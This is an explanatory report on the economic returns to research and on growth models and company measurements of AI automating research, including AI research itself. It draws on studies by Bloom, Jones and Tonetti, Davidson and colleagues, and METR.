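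### Research by other firms

In 2013, Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen published a way to separate useful spillovers from business stealing. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, extend it to 1,985 listed American firms with data up to 2015. The method works because firms with similar technology often sell to different customers. A maker of hearing aids and a maker of power tools may both work on batteries, so each can learn from the other's research without losing sales because of it, whereas two makers of hearing aids can take each other's customers.

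Lucking and his co-authors measure how close two firms are in technology by comparing how their patents are divided among 426 classes. Firms with the same mix score 1, and firms with no classes in common score 0. If one firm has half its patents in batteries and half in motors, and another has all its patents in batteries, they score 0.71. A billion dollars of accumulated research at the second firm adds $710 million to the pool of knowledge available to the first. The same calculation with sales by industry measures how directly firms compete.

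A boom in demand for batteries could raise research and productivity at every firm that makes them, which would look like a spillover. Lucking and his co-authors therefore use changes in state and federal tax credits for research. If California makes its credit more generous, firms with laboratories there do more research for a reason unrelated to demand. The economists can then look for productivity gains at other firms that use similar technology.

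They find large gains from other firms' research and smaller losses to competitors. An extra dollar of research raises output by about 58 cents a year, of which 14 cents go to the firm that pays for it. The social return is therefore about four times the private return. An earlier version, *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* by Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, reported that this ratio had risen from three to four. Spillovers were about as large in the 2010s as in the mid-1980s, after a temporary rise between 1995 and 2004. This is evidence against Fort and colleagues' suggestion that firms now gain less from one another's ideas.

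As a rough illustration, if wages reflect the private return and other work has no spillovers, research that makes up 3 percent of pay would make up about 12 percent when valued by its benefit to society. This correction is much smaller than the factor of 18 from the semi-endogenous model, partly because that model includes gains that build up over decades and reach every country.

The factor of four probably misses some benefits. The sample includes only listed firms with patents, and the method compares firms in the same year, so a discovery that helped all of them equally would not appear as a spillover. This excludes many of the most important benefits of technologies such as electricity or the internet. Other studies of firms and industries disagree about the size of spillovers, and Jones and Summers note that some find little or none.

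### Changes in federal research budgets

In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) use decisions by Congress to study the whole American economy. They collected the research budgets of five federal agencies from 1947 to 2019 and found 257 large changes. They read budget documents, committee reports and newspapers to learn why Congress made each one. They excluded 46 changes that responded to short-term economic conditions, such as the extra health research funding in the 2009 stimulus. Most of the others had long-term aims, such as reaching the moon or reducing deaths from cancer.

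Fieldhouse and Mertens followed productivity for 15 years after each change in civilian research budgets, allowing for earlier trends in productivity, private research and other factors. When higher civilian budgets raised the stock of past government research by 1 percent, productivity hardly changed for several years but was about 0.2 percent higher after 15 years. Patents, new technical books and the number of people with science doctorates all increased before productivity did, which fits this delay.

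Part of the 0.2 percent gain came from roads, schools and other public works, which also expanded after the budget increases. Without that part, the gain is 0.11 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 0.09 to 0.15). In the December 2025 version of their study, Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that an extra dollar of civilian research capital raises output by 1.40 to 2.10 dollars a year. In December 2023, they had estimated 1.50 to 3.00 dollars.

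The return is lower after paying to maintain the stock, which loses about 16 percent of its value a year. With a discount rate of 7 percent and the preferred estimate of 1.71 dollars, each dollar spent brings

1.71 ÷ (0.07 + 0.16) ≈ 7.4 dollars.

Fieldhouse and Mertens cite two similar estimates from 2025, 7.60 dollars from the Congressional Budget Office and roughly 8 dollars from Andrea Gazzani and colleagues. By the same formula, the 58 percent return on private research would be worth about 2.50 dollars if private research loses value at the same rate. One reason for the difference may be that 34 percent of civilian federal research money goes to basic research, compared with 6 percent of private research money.

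The estimates for military research are too imprecise to show whether it raises productivity. Secrecy may limit its spillovers, or they may take longer than 15 years to appear. The civilian result relies heavily on the space race. Without NASA's budgets, the main estimate barely changes, but its confidence interval becomes much wider. When Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate the effects of civilian and military research together without NASA, they can't rule out an effect of zero. Returns today could also differ from the average since the Second World War.

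Fieldhouse and Mertens argue that their results agree with the other studies. If all American research returns 67 percent, as in the Jones and Summers baseline, while civilian public research returns 171 percent and military research returns nothing, then private research must return 56 percent. That is almost exactly what Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen found. But the 67 percent figure depends on the assumption that research causes all growth. If research causes half of growth, the same arithmetic gives private research a return slightly below zero, which contradicts the evidence from firms. The figures also measure different things, because the 67 percent is a return on yearly spending and the 171 percent is a return on an accumulated stock of research that loses value over time. The match is therefore weak evidence that the three estimates are right.

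### From small increases to automated research

Tax credits and budget votes change research effort by modest amounts, while AI could multiply it many times over. The studies above measure the benefit of a small increase in research from today's level, and their results fit very different assumptions about the benefit of a large increase equally well.

Fieldhouse and Mertens's estimate implies that 1 percent more civilian research capital raises productivity by about 0.06 percent. The table shows the productivity gains from larger increases in research capital under two assumptions. The first is that every further 1 percent has the same effect, so each extra dollar raises productivity by less as the stock grows. The second is that every extra dollar raises productivity by as much as the first.

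| Civilian research capital | Same effect for each 1 percent | Same effect for each dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Doubled | +4% | +6% |
| Ten times as large | +15% | +54% |
| A hundred times as large | +32% | +594% |

The two columns are almost the same for the changes Congress made. Choosing between them for a hundredfold increase requires evidence about duplicated research and rising difficulty, which matter more as research effort grows. Data from firms can't settle the choice either, because comparing firms in the same year leaves out any increase in difficulty that affects them all.

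Growth models can be used to estimate how quickly the return might fall as research expands. In the semi-endogenous model with λ = 1 and β = 3, doubling research effort raises output by 8 percent after ten years, while a tenfold increase raises it by 49 percent. The tenfold increase adds nine times as much effort as the doubling, so the gain per unit of extra effort falls from 8 percent to a little over 5. With λ = 0.5, it falls from 4 percent to 2. *Measuring the Social Return to R&D*, a 1997 paper, calculates that with a social return of 30 percent and an ordinary return on capital of 7 percent, the best level of research spending is more than four times the actual level. Even that conservative estimate leaves room for a large expansion, but it also implies that beyond some point another dollar would do more good elsewhere.

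That calculation assumes that a unit of research costs as much as it does now. If AI made research ten times cheaper, today's budget would buy ten times as much of it, and in the model output would be 19 to 49 percent higher after ten years. The return on each dollar would rise even though each unit of research would achieve less than it does today.

The federal studies are also a poor guide to how soon such gains would arrive. After Congress raised a budget, the stock of government research took eight to ten years to reach its peak, so part of the wait for higher productivity came from slow spending. Automated research could avoid much of that delay, but companies would still need time to bring products to market.

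## Models that compare automating research with automating other work

AI could take over ordinary work as well as research, and several economists have built models to compare the two.

### Total gains and gains per dollar

In their Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett think the elasticity of output with respect to labour (how strongly output responds to it) is 0.6, probably around five times the elasticity for research, which implies about 0.12 for research. They don't show how they got the factor of five, but it fits their other figures. They credit research with 0.4 percentage points of TFP growth a year, and if research effort grew by about 3 percent a year, the elasticity would be 0.4 ÷ 3, or about 0.13.

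They also give a figure less favourable to their argument. If research causes all TFP growth, as Bloom and his co-authors assume, the elasticity is about 0.3.

| | Ordinary work | Research |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of output | 0.6 | 0.12 to 0.3 |
| Relative wage bill | 20 | 1 |
| Gain in output from doubling it | 52% | 9% to 23% |
| Elasticity per unit of wages | 0.03 | 0.12 to 0.3 |

This table supports both sides of the dispute. Doubling all ordinary labour adds far more to output than doubling research does. But total wages for ordinary labour are about 20 times those for research, so each dollar of research wages adds 4 to 10 times as much output as a dollar of other wages. If the wage ratio is instead 25 to 35, as official statistics imply, each dollar of research wages adds 5 to 18 times as much.

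These multiples somewhat overstate researchers' contribution. The 0.3 is an elasticity with respect to all research spending, including laboratories and materials. If researchers' pay makes up 60 percent of that spending and accounts for 60 percent of its effect, the multiples fall from 4 to 10 down to 2.4 to 6. Research also takes years or decades to raise output, while ordinary labour raises it immediately.

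The elasticities also suggest where artificial workers would do the most good. Suppose AI systems could do any job as well as a person. Measure labour in units of today's research workforce, so that ordinary work has 20 units and research has 1. If W is ordinary labour, R is research and e is the research elasticity, output is proportional to

W^0.6 × R^e.

For a given total amount of labour, output is highest when W ÷ R equals 0.6 ÷ e. That ratio is 5 if e is 0.12 and 2 if e is 0.3, compared with 20 today. All the first AI workers should therefore go into research, until there are four times as many researchers as now, or ten times as many with the higher elasticity. After that, five of every six additional AI workers should do ordinary work, or two of every three with the higher elasticity. So if AI labour became abundant, most of it would do ordinary work.

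Companies would probably put fewer AI workers into research than this. In the study by Lucking and his co-authors, firms received about a quarter of the gain from research they paid for. If that share applies here, research brings firms only 1 to 2.5 times as much per wage dollar as other work. Partly for this reason, Erdil and Barnett expect companies to deploy most AI systems outside research.

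### Infrastructure and experiments

Erdil and Barnett accept that an AI system that automated all R&D but nothing else would raise annual growth by at least a few percentage points. They doubt that research would be AI's most valuable use. They expect that even after AI has taken over research, it will speed up science mainly by doing other work, such as building the infrastructure that experiments need. For example, an AI system might design a particle accelerator in a day, but people or machines would still have to dig its tunnel.

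AI research is the hardest case for their argument. Better software lets the same chips run more artificial researchers, who can then improve the software again. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that this loop was about as likely as not to keep accelerating if researchers' effort was the only input. Erdil and Barnett now think it is more likely to stall, because AI research also needs computing power for experiments. Experimental computing power and software efficiency have both grown three- to fourfold a year in AI, faster than in the other kinds of software they compare. They take this as a sign that experiments matter, but they admit that it can't show how easily researchers could do without experiments.

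For a rough estimate, they use the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital that Oberfield and Raval found in US manufacturing, which is 0.7. They argue that at this value the software loop would stop after less than a tenfold improvement. The formula for unlimited tasks gives a similar result. If researchers account for half the cost of AI research, an unlimited number of them with a fixed amount of computing power could speed it up fivefold. If they account for a third, the limit is 2.6-fold.

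Evidence from factories is a weak guide to software laboratories, and Erdil and Barnett say that they know of no good estimate for AI research. They add that programming libraries, AI coding tools and laboratory machines have already automated parts of research without a dramatic acceleration. Economists would expect this if research tasks are complements, but it would also happen if the tools had covered only a small part of the work. This past experience is therefore little help in predicting what full automation would do.

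### Automating ideas, goods or both

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, models machines taking over tasks in both production and research. According to Jones and Tonetti, this model holds the productivity of machines and people at each task constant and takes the pace of automation as given. Tasks that machines can't do may hold growth back for a long time. If AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, growth can become explosive, meaning that it speeds up without limit.

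Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu later added machines that improve at the tasks they already do. In their model, growth can stay steady while automation is far from complete, because automation raises capital's share of income and better machines lower it. That could explain why two centuries of automation have not caused explosive growth.

Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek review models of AI and growth in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023). In these models, automating production alone sharply raises growth, while automating research alone may not.

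A simplified model shows why. Let output be

Y = A × K^0.4 × L^0.6,

where K is capital, and let ideas follow the semi-endogenous model with λ = 1 and β = 3. Suppose that machines do all the research and that a fixed share of output pays for them. Research effort then grows as fast as output, and ideas grow a third as fast. In the long run, capital also grows as fast as output. With population growth of n, this gives

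growth of output = (1/3 × growth of output) + (0.4 × growth of output) + 0.6n.

Solving the equation gives output growth of 2.25n. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, income per person grows by 1.25 percent a year. With human researchers it would grow by 0.56 percent, so automating research more than doubles this long-run rate. Growth remains modest because a shortage of workers in ordinary jobs limits output, which limits how many research machines the economy can afford.

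If machines can instead do all the ordinary work, firms no longer run short of workers. A bakery owner who buys more ovens today eventually has nobody to tend them, but one who can also buy robot bakers can keep expanding. Suppose the economy invests 20 percent of its output and 5 percent of its machines wear out each year. If a dollar of machinery produces 40 cents of output a year, about what American capital produces now with people's help, output grows by

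0.2 × 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.03,

or 3 percent a year. If cheap AI systems raise the 40 cents to a dollar, growth is 15 percent a year. Human researchers would go on improving the machines, so growth would keep rising.

| What machines do | Long-run growth in income per person |
|---|---|
| Neither all research nor all ordinary work | 0.56% a year |
| All research | 1.25% a year |
| All ordinary work | Keeps rising |
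| Both | Rises so fast that income becomes infinite on a definite date |

Infinite income is impossible, so economists take a model's prediction of it to mean that growth speeds up until something outside the model, such as a shortage of energy or land, slows it down.

This favours Erdil and Barnett's view, but the result for research depends heavily on how quickly ideas get harder to find (β). In the simplified model, automating research alone also makes growth explode if β is below 1.67. Estimates based on TFP put β between 2.5 and 3, but one of Growiec and colleagues' patent measures implies a value of about 0.5. Even with β = 3, a sudden increase in research can cause a long boom.

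The comparison also assumes that machines do all the ordinary work. If people still have to do a few essential jobs, those jobs can hold back the rest.

### Slow acceleration in Jones and Tonetti's model

Jones and Tonetti estimate how much of past growth depended on automation, then simulate future automation. In the March 2026 draft, a fixed share of output pays for research, and new ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. Automation raises output, which pays for more research, and the resulting ideas make further tasks worth automating.

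They set λ to 1 and β to 3, as above, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks to 0.3. People get 0.5 percent better at their tasks each year. In one scenario, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have in American private business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve 9.5 points a year faster than people, which is their lead in the computer industry.

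| | Like private business | Like the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Over 6% in 2030, almost 10% in 2040 |
| Long run, if all tasks can eventually be automated | Explosive, but only after 2095 or later | Infinite income before 2060 |

In the first scenario, incomes in 2060 are only 13 percent higher than they would be if growth had stayed at 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti also try versions in which people always keep 3 percent of tasks, or in which people's share shrinks towards zero without reaching it. These changes make no visible difference for 75 years in the private-business scenario. They matter much sooner in the computer scenario, where income stays finite if some essential tasks always require people.

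The simulation of the computer scenario starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent, but American business labour productivity grew by only about 2 percent a year from 2017 to 2024. The date 2060 therefore makes more sense as forty years after such a boom begins.

When people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero, the long run depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ. If the economy becomes 1 percent larger, it can pay for enough research and automation to raise income per person by Φ percent. If Φ is below 1, each round of growth produces a smaller one, and growth settles at

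Φ × n ÷ (1 − Φ).

If Φ is above 1, each round is larger than the last and growth explodes. Φ is 0.95 in the private-business scenario and 2.06 in the computer scenario. With population growth of 1 percent, a Φ of 0.95 implies eventual growth of 19 percent a year, though the economy takes centuries to approach that rate.

The 19 percent growth estimate is very sensitive to Φ because Φ, at 0.95, is so close to 1. Jones and Tonetti's formula for Φ uses a long-run capital share of 36 percent. If capital instead kept its 2023 share of 42 percent, Φ would be about 1.16 and growth would eventually explode. Φ also depends on ChatGPT's estimate of how fast machines have taken over tasks. If the true rate was half as high, their approximation gives a Φ of about 0.57 and long-run growth of 1.3 percent.

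The slow start is a sturdier result than the long-run growth rate. Jones and Tonetti give a rule of thumb for the time until income becomes infinite:

years = 1 ÷ ((Φ − 1) × initial growth rate).

With Φ at 1.16 and initial growth of 2 percent, the explosion is about 300 years away, so an economy can satisfy the condition for explosive growth while its growth still looks ordinary for many generations.

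### Fast growth from automated software research

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek find that fully automating software research, combined with 5 percent automation elsewhere, would produce explosive growth within six years.

Their model has several fields of research, and progress in one can speed up research in another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) builds on this model and describes its main condition in terms of the strength of feedback loops. A loop's strength is the product of the elasticities along it. For example, if 1 percent better software makes AI systems 2 percent more capable, and each 1 percent of capability speeds up software research by 0.3 percent, the loop's strength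 is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

With several fields, the loops have to be combined in a matrix of elasticities, which shows how strongly progress in each field responds to the technology of every field, including its own. Growth accelerates by itself if the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a measure of the combined strength of all the loops, is above 1.

A hypothetical case with two fields shows how a little automation outside software could matter. Suppose the loop within software has a strength of 0.9 and the one within all other research has a strength of 0.3. Neither could sustain an acceleration alone. But if 1 percent better software speeds up other research by 0.1 percent, and 1 percent better technology elsewhere speeds up software research by 0.8 percent, the links between the fields raise the combined strength to 1.01. This is just above the threshold of 1, so the acceleration would begin slowly.

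Some of the loops run through the ordinary economy. More capable AI raises output, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop could sustain an acceleration even without better algorithms. Automating ordinary work broadly would then help cause an explosion in AI capabilities, so Erdil and Barnett's path and the research path could reinforce each other.

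### Why the two results differ

Much of the gap between six years and forty or more comes from how fast the automated field is already improving. The economy in Jones and Tonetti's model starts with growth of 2 or 4.2 percent a year. AI software improves much faster. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by two thirds each year. Efficiency therefore triples yearly, which is continuous growth of about 110 percent. The table applies Jones and Tonetti's rule of thumb to all three starting growth rates.

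| Initial growth rate | Φ = 1.1 | Φ = 1.2 | Φ = 2.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (the whole economy) | 500 years | 250 years | 47 years |
| 4.2% (the computer scenario) | 240 years | 120 years | 22 years |
| 110% (AI software) | 9 years | 4.5 years | 10 months |

The rule is only approximate. In the computer scenario it gives 22 years, while the full simulation gives about 40. But it shows that an explosion within a few years doesn't require especially strong feedback if it starts in a field that already triples its efficiency every year.

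Jones and Tonetti's model has one stock of ideas for the whole economy and one process of automation, which covers research and ordinary work together. In this model, AI can't take over software research ten years before it takes over nursing or construction. Davidson and his co-authors assume that software research is fully automated while there is little automation elsewhere, so their result depends on whether AI can take over software research that early.

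How easily tasks substitute for one another matters as much as speed. Jones and Tonetti calculate what happens if machines become infinitely good at 95 percent of tasks and people keep the remaining 5 percent. Output rises by a factor of 20^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ is again the elasticity of substitution. At their value of 0.3, the economy becomes only 3.6 times as large, compared with 20 times at 0.5 and 160,000 times at 0.8. For growth to explode within six years, the feedback loops have to stay strong while software improves enormously. With an elasticity near 0.3, the loops would weaken as soon as other tasks became the bottleneck.

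Spillovers between fields determine whether a software explosion would reach the rest of the economy. If nothing else changed, unlimited software would add only about 2 percent to GDP at an elasticity of 0.5. For larger gains, better software would have to speed up the design of chips, robots, medicines and materials, and firms would have to build and use them.

No single estimate shows which model is closer to the truth. Jones and Tonetti's elasticity describes tasks across the economy and may be too low for software research. The links between fields are even harder to measure, because no field of research has ever run without people. There is stronger evidence on how much the tasks within research depend on one another.

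### Bottlenecks within research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones applies the idea of bottlenecks to research. A project to find a cancer drug, for example, may involve identifying a mutation, working out the shape of a protein, finding a compound that blocks it, and testing the compound in cells, animals and people. In the model, people can do all the tasks but machines can do only some, and a laboratory divides a fixed budget between them to make the fastest progress.

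His main examples use an elasticity of substitution between research tasks of 0.5. Machines and other inputs besides labour account for a third of research spending, and machines do half of the tasks. If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research would speed up by a factor of only 2.25. This factor combines two gains of 50 percent (1.5 × 1.5), one from removing the machines' tasks as a bottleneck and the other from spending the whole budget on people, since the machines' tasks would cost nothing.

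Even that overstates what AI could do, because a laboratory's other inputs include microscopes, buildings and electricity. If AI does only half of the work these inputs now do, infinitely capable AI speeds up research by 44 percent.

Automating tasks that people do now has a much larger effect. The table shows Benjamin Jones's upper limits for infinitely capable machines and the effect these would have on output in the semi-endogenous model with λ = 1 and β = 3.

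| Human research tasks that AI takes over | Research speeds up by a factor of | Output after 10 years | Output in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | +10% | +31% |
| 25% | 4 | +21% | +59% |
| 50% | 9 | +45% | +108% |
| 90% | 225 | 3.9 times as high | 6.1 times as high |

Raising the share of research tasks that are automated from 50% to 90% matters far more than raising it from zero to 50%. While people still do half of the tasks, they limit how much AI can help, however capable it is. Once people do only a tenth, the laboratory can spend its entire budget on that tenth. For example, a laboratory with 100 researchers spread over many tasks could move all of them to the few that AI can't do.

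Benjamin Jones uses making research ten times faster as his standard for "transformative" AI, and asks what that would take. At an elasticity of 0.5, AI has to take over slightly more than half of the tasks that people now do, even if it is infinitely productive at them. It has to be about 100 times as productive as today's machines if it takes over 60 percent of those tasks, and ten times as productive if it takes over 80 percent. With an elasticity of two thirds, the minimum share falls to 30 percent.

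Evidence for the 0.5 comes from work by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones on hundreds of scientific and technical fields. They found that inputs to research were complements in every field, with an elasticity of about 0.5 in the typical field. But they compared teams with different people, so their estimate shows how much a strong colleague can make up for a weak one. It may not be a good guide to how much AI can make up for a shortage of experiments.

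Benjamin Jones notes that his computer takes a minute to do a regression calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, solved an important problem in biology without greatly speeding up drug design as a whole. These cases are good evidence that even after a huge improvement in one task, the other tasks still limit the overall pace of research. They are weaker evidence about AI that could do most of the tasks at once, for which Jones's own model predicts a very different result.

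The limits also vary by field. Pure mathematics and software design consist almost entirely of thinking, so AI could take over nearly every task. Drug development and particle physics depend on experiments that take time and equipment. If AI speeds up only the first group, the slower fields may hold back productivity across the economy. Benjamin Jones calls this a "double bottleneck", with one bottleneck inside research and another in the economy that uses its results.

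An AI system that falls far short of a tenfold acceleration could still be among the most important inventions in history. He compares TFP growth of 1.8 percent a year with 2.6 percent. Over 150 years, the first makes living standards about 15 times as high and the second almost 50 times.

### How close AI research is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues make a rough estimate of whether AI research has reached the point where better AI would keep accelerating progress with no growth in staff or computing power. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests, and calculate that each additional point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 percent. Staff at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which is about 9 percent a point when spread over the 16 points between early 2025 and mid-2026.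 Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high, which would put AI further below the threshold, but they also think the gain per point is rising. The threshold is uncertain because it assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Another estimate they cite suggests ten times, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below the reported gain. They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output across the economy. AI could pass the threshold in narrow capabilities alone, and software and mathematics might then advance quickly while most other work changed slowly.

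## Whether research is being automated before other work

The fastest growth forecasts in the last section assume that AI takes over software research while people still do most other work. The order also determines how much warning a wage-weighted milestone gives. Research receives about 3.5 percent of American wages, so the measure will already be at 96.5 percent when AI automates the first research task if research comes last. If AI takes over all research before any other work, the measure will only reach 3.5 percent, and few people watching it will notice. Automating AI research alone would move it even less. Software accounts for about a third of American R&D, so software research receives roughly 1 percent of wages, and AI research only part of that.

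### Job descriptions

Erdil and Barnett expect research to be automated late. In an essay for Epoch AI, they sorted O*NET's 14 tasks for medical scientists by whether they need only abstract reasoning, meaning work with language, logic or mathematics, such as writing reports or code. Six do: standardising drug doses, teaching, writing journal articles, writing grant applications, helping to develop health standards, and advising doctors and other researchers. The other eight include handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and operating electron microscopes.

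O*NET also rates how important each task is to the job. Only one of the six reasoning tasks is among the five most important, but weighting all 14 tasks by importance lowers the reasoning share only slightly, from 43 to 40 percent.

Erdil and Barnett then had GPT-4.5, a language model from early 2025, sort the tasks of 12 common research occupations by whether they require only abstract reasoning, complex computer work, or physical presence. They concluded that much of research takes physical work or the ability to run a long project independently. By the time AI can do all of that, they argue, it will already have taken over a large share of more routine jobs.

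Some of their labels are debatable. They exclude the planning of disease studies from abstract reasoning, although much of planning is reading and thinking, and include the teaching of laboratory procedures, although a student may need someone to demonstrate at the bench. If planning studies and developing research methods both counted as reasoning, the number of reasoning tasks would rise from six to eight, a majority. The computer-work group also goes out of date quickly, because AI agents can now write and run programs for hours.

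A bigger problem is that Erdil and Barnett labelled only research jobs. To show that research will be automated later than ordinary work, they would have to label ordinary jobs in the same way. Cooks, nurses and shop assistants have to be physically present too, and a robot that can prepare tissue samples might come before one that can clean a hotel room. The labels are good evidence that AI can't take over a whole laboratory job by reasoning alone, but weak evidence that laboratory jobs will be automated later than most others. They also don't apply to fields such as AI research, where hardly anyone works at a bench.

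Counting automated tasks can also give a misleading idea of how much faster research would go, because the tasks left to people become bottlenecks. In *AI in Research & Development*, a talk for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, Benjamin Jones (2026) calculates that if AI did half of a project's tasks instantly and for free, and people did the rest as before, the project would go only twice as fast.

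If six of the medical scientists' 14 tasks became instant and free, their research would speed up by a factor of 14 ÷ 8, or 1.75, assuming all the tasks have equal weight. If the scientists also spread their freed time over the other eight tasks, the factor would be about 3. In both cases, every scientist would still have work to do.

### Why AI research could come early

AI research differs from medical research in several ways that could make it one of the first kinds of work to be automated. For example, AI researchers are highly paid. If the first AI systems that can do a whole job cost a lot to run, companies will use them to replace the highest-paid workers.

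Spending on AI at OpenAI fits this argument. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August the median member of the company's research organisation was using more than 600 dollars' worth of AI a day, and the heaviest tenth of users each used more than 7,000 dollars' worth. These figures use the prices customers pay, which are probably higher than OpenAI's own costs. Over 250 working days, 600 dollars a day comes to 150,000 dollars a year, more than the average American worker's labour income. Few employers would spend close to that much on AI to help a shop assistant.

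Unlike surgeons, AI researchers can also work by trial and error. A system that has one brilliant idea in ten attempts is useful to them if they can easily test all ten, which they can often do on a small model. Benjamin Jones, by contrast, stresses reliability. A score of 98 percent is excellent in an exam, but a rocket with 2 percent of its parts faulty may not fly. Both arguments can be right about different stages of research. When a laboratory chooses among ideas, the best one matters most and the failures do little harm, but one mistake can spoil the large training run that uses the chosen idea.

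AI's breadth of knowledge is an advantage in any field. Jones cites work by Hill and colleagues showing that papers and patents have less impact the further their authors move from their earlier work. The penalty has grown since the 1970s, because there is more to know and nobody can master much of it. Language models are trained on text from every field. This should help most with suggesting new combinations, which is usually an early step in a project. GNoME, a Google DeepMind system, proposed ten times as many stable materials as scientists had known, but people still have to make them and find out what they are useful for.

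AI research is also only lightly regulated, whereas many countries require a licensed person to prescribe a drug or sign a legal document. Companies do restrict their own AI research. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI tightened security around Astra, its newest model, after early signs that it might be dangerously good at hacking. In the following week, the computing power devoted to training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent. Computing power for experiments on other models rose by 17 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the fall. This was one week at one company, but it suggests that restrictions on a single model mostly shift research to other models. A law that covered every model would leave less room for such a shift.

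Finally, AI companies know AI research better than any other job. They have years of their own code and experiment records to train on, and their staff can tell good results from bad. They also decide what to automate first, so if they expect research to be automated early, they may make it happen. OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Governments may also encourage companies to put research first, since automating research on chips, weapons or cyber defence would add more to national power than automating shops.

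Erdil and Barnett think AI companies would earn more by automating ordinary office work, such as operating business software, than by building a brilliant assistant for biologists. That is plausible for biology, where most of the benefit of a discovery goes to other people, but less convincing for AI research, because a company that improves its own models can sell the improvement to all its customers.

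### Measurements inside AI companies

Anthropic has tried to measure how much of its AI research Claude does, using a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). The journalist Anjaly Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude "led" 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February, and that more than 90 percent was rated at the level of collaboration or above.

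| Level | What AI does | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Works with no person involved | None |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of a task under close direction | More than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Does less, or nothing | Less than 10% |

The rise in the share of research tasks that AI leads, from under 1 to 26 percent, probably exaggerates how much changed in six months. "Leads" is a threshold, and if many tasks were just below it in February, a moderately better model would have moved them all above it at about the same time. The share also depends on how Anthropic divides research into tasks and how much each task counts. An AI system that leads a quarter of the tasks may contribute much less than a quarter of the progress if people still lead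 the hardest ones.

Anthropic made these measurements itself, using Slack messages and other internal records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that AI developers have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. When Anthropic published the index in September, it was still planning to bring in outside evaluators with access to internal data, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*.

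In the same month, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This too is a company's assessment of its own product, and OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary.

Among tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that agents completed successfully, more than half needed at least one human intervention. Agents therefore finished fewer than half of these successful tasks alone, and the share must be lower among all attempted tasks, which include failures. If agents succeeded at 70 percent of such tasks, for example, they would finish fewer than 35 percent without help. Another AI system judged which tasks had succeeded, and OpenAI left out those with an unclear outcome. OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks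 get more complex, so the multi-day tasks in its definition of an intern probably need even more.

By August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation. Before June, their total running time was less than the time people worked. Running time is a poor measure of contribution because an agent that monitors a training run all night adds a full workday to the total. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

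Automating one step also makes the others more important. At Anthropic, Claude writes about 80 percent of the code, and human review of that code has become the constraint, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI's researchers now run more experiments each than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025. Its computing power also grew over that time, so AI agents aren't the only cause of the increase.

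### An outside check at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR (2026) had already reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with automated R&D, and said that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. It objected in particular to the staff survey, because the sample was small and people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

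Anthropic then gave METR access to internal data for about 11 weeks, from August to October, and METR published its findings on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-defined tasks. On the company's own index of test scores, the pace rose 1.9-fold, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is less certain in its overall judgement and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

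METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI but considers that figure very uncertain. If both estimates are right, AI alone raised the pace of improvement to about 1.7 times its old level. Most of the help came from AI working as an assistant, and METR saw only early signs of a larger role for fully autonomous work.

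Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. In informal polls, those using the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with the previous model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considers these answers very weak evidence. The two figures are compatible, however. If AI made 46 percent of the work 12 times as fast and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would be about 1.7 times as fast.

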